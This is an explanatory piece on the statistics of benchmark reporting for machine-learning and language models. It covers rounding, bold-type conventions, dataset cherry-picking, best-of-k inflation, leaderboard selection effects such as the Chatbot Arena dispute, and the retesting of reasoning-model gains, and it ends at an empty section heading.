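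Checking the arithmetic of reported scores can sometimes replace rebuilding a system. One paper on predicting premature births reported near-perfect scores on data with 38 positive and 262 negative cases, using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 possible ways of distributing the cases among the folds, and none could produce the scores. The scores would be possible if the test data included the artificial positive cases generated for training. Another team had already reached the same conclusion about this paper and ten similar ones by reimplementing their methods.

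Language-model papers usually print only one accuracy figure for each benchmark, so a reader can check whether the figure is possible but can't compare it with related scores. Even this check requires enough digits, which is an argument against rounding as heavily as Clymo recommends. Rounded to two decimals, the correct accuracy of 0.8464 and the altered 0.8474 both become 0.85, so the reader can't detect the error. Printing the extra digits next to a standard error keeps the information without suggesting that every digit is meaningful.

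### Rounding compared with other errors

Rounding is usually a reader's smallest concern. The paired comparison on Test X has a standard error of 1.4 points, and adding a rounding error of 0.04 points would leave that figure unchanged to two decimals. Even rounding both scores to whole points would only increase it to about 1.5. Training noise of half a point in an average over six benchmarks is more than ten times the typical rounding error.

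The robotics benchmark LIBERO has test suites of 500 trials each. By a formula from Jiang and colleagues, a lead of less than 0.6 points on one suite can't be significant, however the individual trials turned out. Such a lead would be doubtful even if scores weren't rounded to one decimal. Using published scores alone, Jiang and colleagues could establish significance for only 19.8% of the claims to a new LIBERO record, mainly because papers didn't publish results for each trial.

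Rounding matters more when a claimed gain is a few tenths of a point and the other errors are small enough for a gain that size to be meaningful. On QQP, which has 40,430 questions, the standard deviation between retrained models was 0.07 points, so rounding to one decimal would hide much of the variation. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed models for losses as small as 0.3 points over about 20,000 questions, which also requires more than one decimal.

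Authors also round their error estimates, which can matter more than rounding the scores. In Liu and Wu's comparison of two image-reading models, the scores were 64.7 ± 0.1 and 63.5 ± 0.2. As printed, these figures give a gap of 5.4 times the standard deviation of a difference between single runs. But a printed 0.1 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, and a printed 0.2 anything from 0.15 to 0.25. With rounding in all four numbers taken into account, the gap could be anywhere from 3.8 to 8.2 standard deviations.

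## What does a bold or underlined number tell the reader?

In most results tables, bold type marks the best score in each column, which is the highest for accuracy and the lowest for an error rate. Many authors also underline the second best. In the invented table, the new method's scores on Test X (84.4) and Test Y (36.7) and its average (64.2) would be bold, as would baseline B's score on Test Z (71.9).

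Some authors use the same marks differently. In *Naive Automated Machine Learning*, Mohr and Wever (2021) underline scores they consider as good as the best one. In tables of statistical tests, bold can mark statistical significance. An example in *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) uses bold for p-values below 0.01 and italics for those below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference.) A reader used to that convention could easily mistake a bold benchmark score for a significant one, so a caption should explain the marks.

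### Order without distance

Bold type for the best score shows only which method ranked first. It looks the same whether the lead is 0.1 points or 10, and whether the test has 30 questions or 30,000.

Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, gives the counts from a real comparison between a large language model and a graph neural network, a network designed for data made up of linked items. Both had to recognise natural mixtures of two languages. Each question paired a sentence from real use with a copy that switched languages at a different point, and the program had to pick the real one. There were 11 language pairs, including these four:

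| Language pair | Questions | Only the language model right | Only the graph network right | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish–English | 216 | 64 | 30 | 15.7 |
| Danish–English | 1,000 | 159 | 198 | 3.9 |
| Turkish–German | 553 | 113 | 103 | 1.8 |
| Chinese–English | 201 | 44 | 46 | 1.0 |

In a conventional table, the language model would get seven bold scores and the graph network four. The language model's 34-question lead on Turkish–English would look the same as the graph network's two-question lead on Chinese–English. The difference was significant under McNemar's test for only two of the 11 pairs, Turkish–English and Danish–English.

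Authors sometimes also base their written claims on the order of the scores. In the undated essay *A Modest Proposal*, a reviewer for ACL, a leading conference on language processing, describes a paper that compared a new model with two older ones on six scores. The reviewer changed the numbers but kept the gaps. According to the paper, the new model outperformed all existing methods on four scores and had "comparable performance" on the other two. In fact, it tied on two of the four and led by 0.2 and 0.1 on the others. On the two "comparable" scores, it was behind by 0.6 and 0.4. The scores use different scales, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing on each, but the paper gave no reason for counting small leads and ignoring larger deficits.

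### How many bold numbers chance produces

Suppose a table compares five equally good methods on six benchmarks. If luck on one benchmark is independent of luck on the others and there are no ties, each method has a 1 in 5 chance of the top score in any column. The chance that a given method tops at least one column is

$$1-\left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^6 \approx 0.74$$

and on average it tops 6/5, or 1.2. It has a 34% chance of topping two or more and a 10% chance of topping three or more. A new method that is no better than its four rivals therefore has about three chances in four of earning a bold number. With twelve columns, the chance rises to 93%.

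Papers often include several versions of their own method. If three of the five rows are versions of the new method, and no row is better than any other, the probability that one of the three tops a given column is 3/5. Together they top 3.6 of the six columns on average, and they have a 54% chance of topping at least four, which would put most of the bold type in the new method's part of the table.

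Benchmark scores are rarely independent. All the scores in a row usually come from one trained model, so a lucky training run can raise several of them at once. Authors may also calculate several scores from the same answers. The average column is calculated from the other columns, so it isn't a separate test.

Correlation between columns leaves the average number of wins at 1.2 but makes the wins cluster. In the extreme case, the same luck decides all six columns, so a method has a 20% chance of winning all of them and an 80% chance of winning none. With independent columns, the chance of winning all six is 1 in 15,625. Correlation thus makes a mediocre method less likely to get any bold numbers, but much more likely to get a whole row of them.

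A method with less stable scores also gets the best score more often than equally good methods. If one of five equally good methods has twice the standard deviation of the others and the scores follow bell curves, it gets the best score in about 31% of columns instead of 20%. It also comes last more often, but tables rarely mark the lowest score.

### Other ways to mark the invented table

An author could leave baseline B's 71.9 on Test Z unmarked. The table would then have three bold numbers, all in the new method's row, and every score would still be correct. Readers who look only at the bold numbers would miss that the new method lost on the test with the most questions. The reviewer in *A Modest Proposal* has seen authors do this, and also move better scores to another section of the table to avoid marking them.

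The second tactic would also work here. If the author put baseline B under a separate heading, such as "models trained on extra data", the new method would be compared only with baseline A and would have the best score in all four columns. Such groups can be sensible, because a small model may be useful even if a model a hundred times its size scores higher. They are misleading if the author chose them after seeing which baseline scored higher than the new method. Marking the best overall score as well as the best in each group would avoid most of the problem.

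The bold average is misleading even under the usual convention, because most of the new method's lead over baseline B comes from one question on Test Y. Without that test, the new method would lead both baselines by only 0.25 points, but its average would still be in bold.

Authors can also add columns. If the three methods are equally good, the new one has a one-in-three chance of coming first on each added benchmark, so six more benchmarks would give it two more bold numbers on average and a 91% chance of at least one. Splitting an existing benchmark by topic also adds columns. Each part has fewer questions than the whole, so a weaker method has a better chance of coming first on some of the parts.

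### Choosing which columns to show

Leaving out unfavourable columns can improve a table more than adding favourable ones. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, using the collection of datasets they maintain. Each dataset contains series of measurements over time, such as heartbeats, that a program has to classify. A standard baseline gives each new series the class of the most similar series in the training data.

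The researchers wrote a fictional report on a new similarity measure called FQT, using real results. In the report's table, FQT had a lower error rate than the standard measure on all 20 datasets. FQT, short for "First Quarter Truncation", discards the first quarter of every series and applies the standard measure to the rest. It improved on the standard measure by at least one percentage point on 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive, and all 19 were in the table. On one of the datasets left out, accuracy fell by 23 points.

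Dau and colleagues cite papers that used 22, 11 or 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining the selection, but they don't accuse anyone of cheating. They also praise a team that used 17 datasets and explained that its algorithm was too slow for larger ones. For several years, before giving researchers access, the archive's maintainers asked them to promise informally to test on every dataset. Some then tested on only a few.

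In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods that people actually use on subsets of 13 datasets, to measure how much the choice of datasets affects the ranking. They say most studies report four datasets. By choosing which four to report, a researcher could make any one of 6 methods (46%) rank first and any one of 10 (77%) rank in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

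These figures show what an author could do by searching all 715 possible sets of four, not how often anyone does it. Some changes in ranking may also reflect real strengths, since a method can suit electricity demand better than tourism. A claim to be the best at forecasting in general would still be wrong for most of those six methods.

### How common is selective highlighting?

There seems to be no published count of how many language-model papers mark or select their results in these ways. *A Modest Proposal* calls tricks with bold type common, but that is one reviewer's impression.

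Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* lists eight such practices, including choosing training runs, datasets, metrics or baselines to make a new model look best. His survey of ten highly cited papers from a computer-vision conference omits that practice because it happens "behind the scenes" and is hard to detect in a finished paper. None of the ten papers reported uncertainty or a significance test, so readers could compare models only by the order and size of their scores.

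The closest audit, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), comes from another field. It reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Seventy-six claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, and four reported doing worse. Two articles highlighted only the results for their most successful equation, and three compared their method with a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text. The audit covers which results and comparisons the articles emphasized, not their use of bold type, and its rates may not apply to language models.

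A program could easily check whether the bold number in each column is the best one, and whether any column has no bold number. It could not find benchmarks that the authors ran but left out of the paper.

### Marking every score that could be the best

Authors can mark every score that their experiment couldn't distinguish from the best, rather than only the top score. Mohr and Wever do this in a comparison of programs that automatically choose and tune a learning algorithm. They tested each program on ten random splits of every dataset and put the lowest average error rate in bold. They underline another result if a test at the 5% level found no significant difference from the best, or if the gap was less than one percentage point. Other symbols mark results that are better or worse than their own method's by a statistically significant gap of at least one point.

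The one-point rule prevents a tiny difference from counting as an improvement just because the experiment was large enough to detect it. Mohr and Wever acknowledge that such a difference can matter in some applications. They do not report average ranks, a common way of summarising results across many datasets, because these hide which datasets a program won on and by how much.

Under the significance rule, all twelve numbers in the invented table would be in bold, because no method is far enough behind the leader for a paired comparison to detect the gap. For the average score, the gap would have to be about 6 points to be detectable.

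However, two results that a test can't distinguish may still differ. Williams compared two programs that judge from video whether a particular mouse is visible, one using logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and the other a small neural network. The difference had a p-value of 0.38, so this kind of table would mark both. He then calculated a 66% probability that the true difference was negligible, defined as less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the paired differences. There was a 33% probability that logistic regression was better by more than that, and a 1% probability that the neural network was. Williams requires 95% for a conclusion, so he couldn't conclude either that the programs were equivalent or that one was better.

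On Danish–English, by contrast, the graph network's lead was just significant, but the same kind of calculation gave a 43% probability that the difference was negligible.

Another objection is that noisier experiments produce more bold numbers. On Test Y, a baseline with only 6 of 30 correct answers (20.0%) would be marked as indistinguishable from the new method's 36.7%. With 3,000 questions, the baseline would have to score within about 1.7 points of the new method to be marked this way. If readers count bold numbers, this rewards researchers for testing their method on too few questions.

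The objection is weaker if the caption defines bold as "could be the best". Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason described a formal version of this in 2011, called the *model confidence set*. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they perform equally well. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes a model and tests the rest, stopping when it can no longer reject equality. At a confidence level of 95%, the remaining set should contain the best model in about 95% of repetitions. A noisy experiment leaves a large set, which correctly shows that the experiment ruled out few models.

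Marks that depend on a significance test can also be unstable. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, tested a program that rates the strength of emotions in tweets, with and without one of its components. He repeated the comparison 20 times, changing only the random seed that divided the data. The version with the component always had a slightly higher correlation with the reference ratings, by 0.006 to 0.018. The difference was significant in only seven of the 20 repetitions, so the seed would have decided whether the table showed a tie. Testing every cell of a large table will also produce some significant differences by chance, unless the authors correct for the number of tests.

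### Printing the difference

Bestgen recommends reporting the difference between two systems with its confidence interval. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives similar advice: start with the size of the effect in natural units and treat the p-value as secondary. For the new method and baseline B, the rule of thumb for paired comparisons gives these results:

| | Lead over baseline B (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
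|---|---|---|
| Test X | +0.8 | −2.4 to +4.0 |
| Test Y | +3.3 | −14 to +21 |
| Test Z | −0.3 | −3.1 to +2.5 |
| Average | +1.3 | −4.6 to +7.2 |

The largest lead has by far the widest interval, which bold type would not show. The intervals, like the standard errors used to compute them, leave out training noise.

An interval also avoids a sharp line between winning and tying. In another of Bestgen's examples, five programs judged whether reviewers liked particular features of a laptop. MEMNET and ATAE LSTM both scored higher than the weakest program, TD LSTM, but only MEMNET's lead was significant. The lower ends of the two intervals were almost identical, so the evidence for the two leads was much more alike than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. BERT SPC led MEMNET by almost 5 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 8. Bestgen concludes that this improvement could be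 substantial but deserves another test on new data.

This format can be hard to produce, because an exact paired interval requires both systems' answers to every question, and authors often don't have a rival model's answers. Bestgen suggests that researchers publish their systems' answers and that benchmark organisers calculate the intervals. A table of differences can be selective too, because authors choose which rival's scores to subtract. Against baseline A, the new method's average lead would be 2.4 points instead of 1.3.

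### Using no marks

Authors can leave the scores unmarked. In a table as small as the invented one, readers can find the highest number themselves and see that 84.2 is close to 84.4. A table with 20 rows and 12 columns is much harder to read without highlighting. For results that fill several pages, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, prefer a few summary plots to full tables, even tables that highlight the best method and include proper tests. They suggest moving the full table to an appendix or publishing it online with the code. They also recommend plotting the spread of individual runs, which shows when a method with a lower typical score sometimes matches the leader.

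## How much does reporting the best of several attempts inflate a score?

If a researcher trains the same method ten times and reports only the highest score, that score will exceed the method's average by about one and a half standard deviations. This is the winner's curse, in which a result chosen because it is the highest tends to overstate the true value. Readers don't see the other nine scores, so they can't tell the reported score from the result of a single run.

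### The best of several equally good runs

Suppose that a run scores $x$ or less with probability $F(x)$. The highest of $k$ independent runs is $x$ or less only if all of them are, which has probability $F(x)^k$. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, differentiate this to get the distribution of the highest score. Its mean is

$$\int x\,k\,f(x)\,F(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

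where $f$ is the derivative of $F$. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral equals $\mu + c_k\sigma$, where $c_k$ depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs, $k$ | Excess in standard deviations, $c_k$ | Excess if $\sigma$ = 0.5 points | Excess if $\sigma$ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
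| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

A reasonable estimate of training noise in an average over six mathematics benchmarks is half a point. For repeated runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks, the noise is typically 1.5 points. The first few extra runs raise the best score most, with an increase from one run to three adding almost as much as an increase from 10 to 100.

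The formula can be checked against the scores of the small reasoning model that took the 2024 AIME test 64 times. Its mean score was 31.2, with a standard deviation of 5.9, so the best of 64 runs should be about 14 points above the mean. The actual best score was 43.3, which is 12 points above the mean.

The formula assumes that the scores are independent. When two prompts are tested on the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set moves both scores together and doesn't affect which is higher. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 29%.

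### When some attempts are really better

Researchers also choose among checkpoints, prompts and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that they fix before training). Some of these are better than others, so the winner's lead is partly real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result to separate the two parts. In its simplest form, the attempts' true performance has a standard deviation of $s$ and the test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $e$. The winner then leads the average attempt by $c_k\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, but only a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of that lead is real. The rest,

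$$c_k\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

is luck.

If a researcher tries ten equally good prompts on a test with 1.5 points of noise, the best one appears to be 2.3 points above average through luck alone. If the prompts' true performance also varies by 1.5 points, the best one appears to be 3.3 points above average, and half of that lead is real. Choosing a prompt on the test set can therefore find a better one and still overstate how good it is.

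How much of the best run's lead over the average run is real also depends on whether the claim is about that particular model or the training method. One seed may produce a model that really is better, but if the claim is about the method, the whole lead is inflation, because a new training run can be expected to get only an average seed.

### Unequal tuning

If the new method and the baseline get the same number of attempts and their scores vary equally, reporting the best attempt inflates both scores by the same amount on average. But if researchers try 20 settings for their own method and run the baseline once, the new method will lead by 1.87 standard deviations on average, even when the two are equally good. With 20 attempts against five, the expected lead is still 0.7 standard deviations.

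Bajgar and colleagues measured this inflation with a program that answers questions about children's books. They trained it 197 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters and used the results to estimate the expected score of the best model from a smaller number of attempts. The expected score was 61.3% with one attempt, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with 20. A researcher who reported the best of five attempts for one copy of this program and a single attempt for an identical copy would therefore expect the first to score 2 points higher from the extra tuning alone.

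These scores came from a test set that wasn't used to choose the winner, so picking the best attempt did not inflate the chosen model's 63.3%. The comparison is still unfair because the baseline didn't get as many attempts.

### Seed picking on 2,047 datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured several kinds of selection on 2,047 datasets, each a table whose rows a program must sort into two classes. Roth scored the programs by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

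One experiment compared the best result from several seeds with the average on 1,965 of the datasets. For random forests, which combine many partly random decision trees, the best of 10 seeds was 0.016 higher than the average, and the best of 100 was 0.026 higher. For logistic regression the difference was zero, because that program finds the same solution with every seed.

The ratio of 0.026 to 0.016 is 1.6, the same as the ratio of 2.51 to 1.54 in the table above, so the effect grew with the number of seeds as the formula predicts. Its size is less certain, because in a separate experiment in the same paper the gain from the best of 10 seeds was 0.045, almost three times the 0.016 here.

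The inflation was much smaller on large datasets, where each score is more precise. In another experiment, the best of 10 seeds added 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000, 0.007 with 5,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. Roth concludes that the effect vanishes by 5,000 rows, but that threshold is doubtful because the inflation hardly changed between 500 and 2,000 rows, then dropped when the experiment narrowed from 239 datasets to the 152 largest. The change of datasets may explain some of the drop.

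By contrast, the gain from picking hyperparameters by test score shrank only slightly on large datasets. Roth compared the best of 10 configurations with one chosen at random and found a gain of 0.040 on the full collection and 0.035 on datasets cut to 100,000 rows. More data reduces the effect of luck but not the real differences between configurations, which Roth says account for about 92% of the gain on these large datasets.

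Using the test data to decide when to stop training, which is a way of picking the best checkpoint, added 0.008 to the score. None of these programs was a language model, so the size of the effect may be different for language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of program.

### Picking the best prompt

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied prompt tuning with 11 open language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two automatic tuners tried out prompts under four budgets and produced a shortlist each time. The researchers then scored every shortlisted prompt on a separate pool of questions.

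By the paper's estimate, reporting the highest score from that pool inflated results by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the tuner. In 67 of 176 cases, it also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

The paper's correction, SIREN, randomly splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, one half sets each prompt's weight and the other half supplies the scores. SIREN then averages the ten results. Its average error was at most 0.2 points for each combination of subject and tuner, and it gave the wrong verdict in 9 of the 176 cases.

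This comparison exaggerates the winner's curse. The reference value uses SIREN's weighting, which gives a prompt that scores 10 points higher only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the score of an average prompt on the shortlist, and a large part of the 1 to 3 points may be the best prompt's real advantage over an average one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they compare have different targets.

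Another method in the study better estimates the effect of luck. It picks the single best prompt on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half, again over ten splits. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the highest scores from the full pool, so luck probably inflated those highest scores by about that much, enough to make a small loss look like a gain.

The inflation can be far larger when a program makes many choices using only a few questions. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. When the set had 16 questions, the final score was on average 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions not used in the process. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

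They found the same problem in the internal scores of GEPA, a published program for improving prompts. When GEPA used 16 validation questions from a school mathematics test, its own scores showed a 6.2-point gain for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse on fresh questions.

### The top of a leaderboard

Ranking models on a leaderboard also selects the best of several scores, even if every developer submits only one model. A model ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the questions happened to suit it. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this second effect for 14 benchmarks.

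On SWE-bench Verified, the method randomly draws 268 of the 500 tasks, allowing repeats, and ranks all 173 models on them. It then measures how much the top model's score in that draw exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. The correction for first place is the average of this difference over 5,000 draws, scaled to the full number of tasks. The method calculates a separate correction for each lower place in the same way.

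In a snapshot from February 2026, two entries shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is approximate, since a robustness check in the same paper gives 1.1 to 1.2. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks.

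Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking the models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winner's original score was off by 2.4 points on average, and its corrected score was off by 0.7. Both errors would be smaller on the full benchmarks, which have more tasks.

A corrected score is a better estimate of how good the winner is, but it doesn't show whether the better model won. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated models whose true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%. On 500 tasks, the winner's score is 1.23 points too high on average before correction and 0.22 points too high after it, but the weaker model still wins 43% of the time. The correction lowers the score of whichever model ranks first, so it can't make up for 500 tasks being too few to rank the two reliably.

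The same thing happens with the real scores. Correction lowers the third-place entry on SWE-bench Verified from 78.8% to 78.2%, but the leaders' scores fall further, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. In the random draws, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry 26.4%. Xu and colleagues therefore also publish a range of plausible ranks for each model and place 13 models in the leading group.

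The correction can also be too large when one model is clearly better. With true success rates of 50% and 60%, the winner's score is inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracts about 0.18 points. The method also corrects only for chance in which questions the benchmark includes, not for versions that a developer tested and never submitted.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

A dispute over Chatbot Arena concerned unpublished versions of models. On this leaderboard, members of the public see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

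Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could then decide which one to release. In the month or so before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

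Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena's operators about how much such testing raises a score. In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 100 points. The operators object in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this result depends entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose themselves. LMArena's published reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

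Both figures are consistent with the formula for the best of $k$. A gain of 100 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 54 points, and a gain of 11 from 50 versions requires about 5. Voting noise alone is unlikely to produce a standard deviation as large as 54. The reply mentions two scores for the same model, 1069 and 1054, and gives the first an interval of ±27 points. That interval corresponds to a standard error of about 14 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 28 points.

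Versions of a model can also differ in quality, which would make the standard deviation larger. The operators argue that the increase in score from these differences isn't bias, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. They are right about the score of the released model, but comparing one company's best of 27 attempts with a competitor's single attempt is another case of unequal tuning.

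The operators also point out that votes cast after a model's release reduce the bias. These fresh votes work like a second test, but if the old votes still count, the bias shrinks only gradually. If 3,000 early votes made a score 11 points too high, another 2,000 would leave it about 7 points too high. The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

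They also stressed that they publish only the score of the version that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing, because a company can still release its highest-scoring version while the other scores stay hidden. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. By the formula, cutting the number of equally good versions from 27 to three would reduce the expected excess from 2.0 standard deviations to 0.85.

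### A separate set for the final score

The most direct remedy is to choose on one set of questions and report the score on another. Researchers usually call the first a validation set and the second a held-out or test set. Bajgar and colleagues extend their formula to this case. If the validation and test scores of different runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected test score of the chosen run is

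$$\mu_{\text{test}} + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\,c_k$$

When only the seed varied, the correlation between validation and test scores was 0.10 for a program that recognises images and 0.18 for the one that answers questions about books. Choosing the best of five seeds on the validation set would therefore raise the expected test score by only about 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, while choosing on the test set would raise it by 1.16. When the hyperparameters varied as well, the correlation for the second program was 0.83, because some settings really were better on both sets.

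A held-out set only works if the researchers don't use it to make further choices. If they look at the test score, change the method and test again, the test set becomes another validation set. The set also needs enough questions. Hu and Tang set aside 64 questions and used them only to compare the original instructions with the final ones. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

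Authors can also choose which datasets to report, and asking them to report more doesn't solve the problem. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, prove that an author who can leave out slightly more than half of a large collection can usually make a useless method look significantly better. For example, if a method has no effect on 100 datasets, the best 50 results average about 0.8 standard deviations above zero, while a one-sided test on 50 datasets requires only 0.23 for significance. They propose that an inspector test the method on additional datasets after publication and check whether the average gain is the same.

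### Stating the number of attempts

If a paper states how many attempts each method received, readers can roughly correct for selection themselves. Suppose a new method's best score from ten seeds beats a baseline's single run by 1 point, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of half a point. Selection alone would produce a lead of about 0.8 points.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, suggest reporting more than the best result. From the results of all the settings that a researcher tried, they estimate the expected validation score of the best model for every smaller number of attempts. If the $m$ results in ascending order are $x_1$ to $x_m$, the estimate for a budget of $n$ attempts is

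$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m, \qquad w_j = \frac{j^n-(j-1)^n}{m^n}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the probability that $x_j$ is the highest of $n$ random draws from the list. With five results of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, the estimate is 72.0 for one attempt, which is the plain mean, and 72.8 for the best of two. Calculating the estimate requires no extra training, because the researcher already has all the results.

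The better method can depend on the computing budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two programs that rate the sentiment of a text. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to ten attempts, and a neural network did with more. They also repeated a comparison of two ways to use a pretrained language model, keeping it fixed or training it further. Keeping it fixed was better with roughly six hours to a day of computing, as the original study had found, but further training was better with ten days.

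*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this estimate tends to be too low and derives an unbiased alternative. The estimate is low because the formula can draw the same run more than once, and a repeat can't raise the best score. In the example, counting only pairs of different runs raises the estimate for two attempts from 72.8 to 73.0. The pass@k formula for coding tests avoids this bias in the same way.

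Bajgar and colleagues propose Boo($n$), short for "best out of $n$". It uses nearly the same calculation, but ranks runs by validation score and averages their test scores. Researchers choose one value of $n$, such as five, and estimate the expected best of five for every method, however many runs each one had. This removes the advantage of running more seeds, and it suits people who would train several models and keep the best. The mean is more useful to someone who can train only one model.

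Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent, as they are with random seeds or randomly chosen settings. Researchers who tune by hand use each result to decide what to try next, so their twentieth attempt isn't a random draw from the same distribution as the first. Neither formula gives a reliable correction in that case. Readers could still see whether the baseline had a fair chance if the paper reported how many attempts each method received.

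## Did published gains hold up when others tested them again?

When researchers tested published gains again, some disappeared, some shrank and some held up well. Luck in the original experiment explains only some of the failures. In other cases, authors had scored the baseline too low or tested the two models under different conditions. Running more seeds would have given the same misleading result in those cases.

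### Many reasoning models, one set-up

In early 2025, many groups used reinforcement learning to improve small reasoning models and reported large gains. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Andreas Hochlehnert, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues) retested 33 models, including the models these groups had started from. The original developers' test conditions had varied widely. They averaged scores over 1 to 64 answers per AIME question, set the temperature between 0 and 0.7, and cut answers off at limits ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

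The new tests used the same software and the same type of rented chip for every model. Each model was given the prompt format it was designed for and the sampling settings that worked best for it. The six mathematics benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The tests used ten seeds for each of the first three, which have only 30 or 40 questions each, and three seeds for each of the others.

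Two of the models, Open-RS2 and DeepScaleR, show how the results differed. Both come from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small model whose AIME scores varied so much between runs. On AIME 2024, the starting model averaged 28.7 with a standard deviation of 4.8 across the ten runs. Open-RS2 averaged 31.3 with a standard deviation of 7.7, and DeepScaleR 37.0 with 6.6. Dividing a lead by its standard error gives the $t$ statistic:

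$$t_{\text{Open-RS2}} = \frac{31.3-28.7}{\sqrt{(7.7^2+4.8^2)/10}} \approx 0.9 \qquad t_{\text{DeepScaleR}} = \frac{37.0-28.7}{\sqrt{(6.6^2+4.8^2)/10}} \approx 3.2$$

With ten runs of each model, a lead is significant at the 5% level if $t$ is above about 2.1. DeepScaleR's lead is clearly significant, but Open-RS2's is not.

In the new test on AIME 2024, the 95% interval for Open-RS2's lead goes from −3.5 to +8.7 points. This contradicts a gain as large as the 10 to 15 points its developers had reported on several benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out a gain of a few points.

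Evaluation noise probably doesn't explain the original Open-RS result. Hochlehnert and colleagues list its AIME score as an average of 32 answers per question, which would reduce a standard deviation of 7.7 points to about 1.4. A low baseline, different test settings or choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance could each have caused a larger error, but the new test doesn't show which did.

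The ± figures come from testing one trained model repeatedly, so they omit training noise. In the *DyJR* experiments, retraining gave standard deviations of up to 2.6 points on a single benchmark. If retraining DeepScaleR gave a standard deviation of 2 points, its $t$ would fall from 3.2 to about 2.5. All ten runs also used the same 30 problems, so the ± figures don't include noise from the choice of questions. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.0 points on the 30 different problems of AIME 2025 is therefore useful extra evidence.

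The paper overstates the noise in one place. Its text gives the standard deviation across 20 seeds as 5 to 15 points, but in the main results, which use different sampling settings, the largest value is 9.0 and most of those for AIME and AMC are between 3 and 6. If the answers are independent, the true standard deviation on a 30-question test can be at most 9.1 points, which happens when every question has a 50% chance of success. The 15 may be the distance between the best and worst runs.

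### How many of the gains were real?

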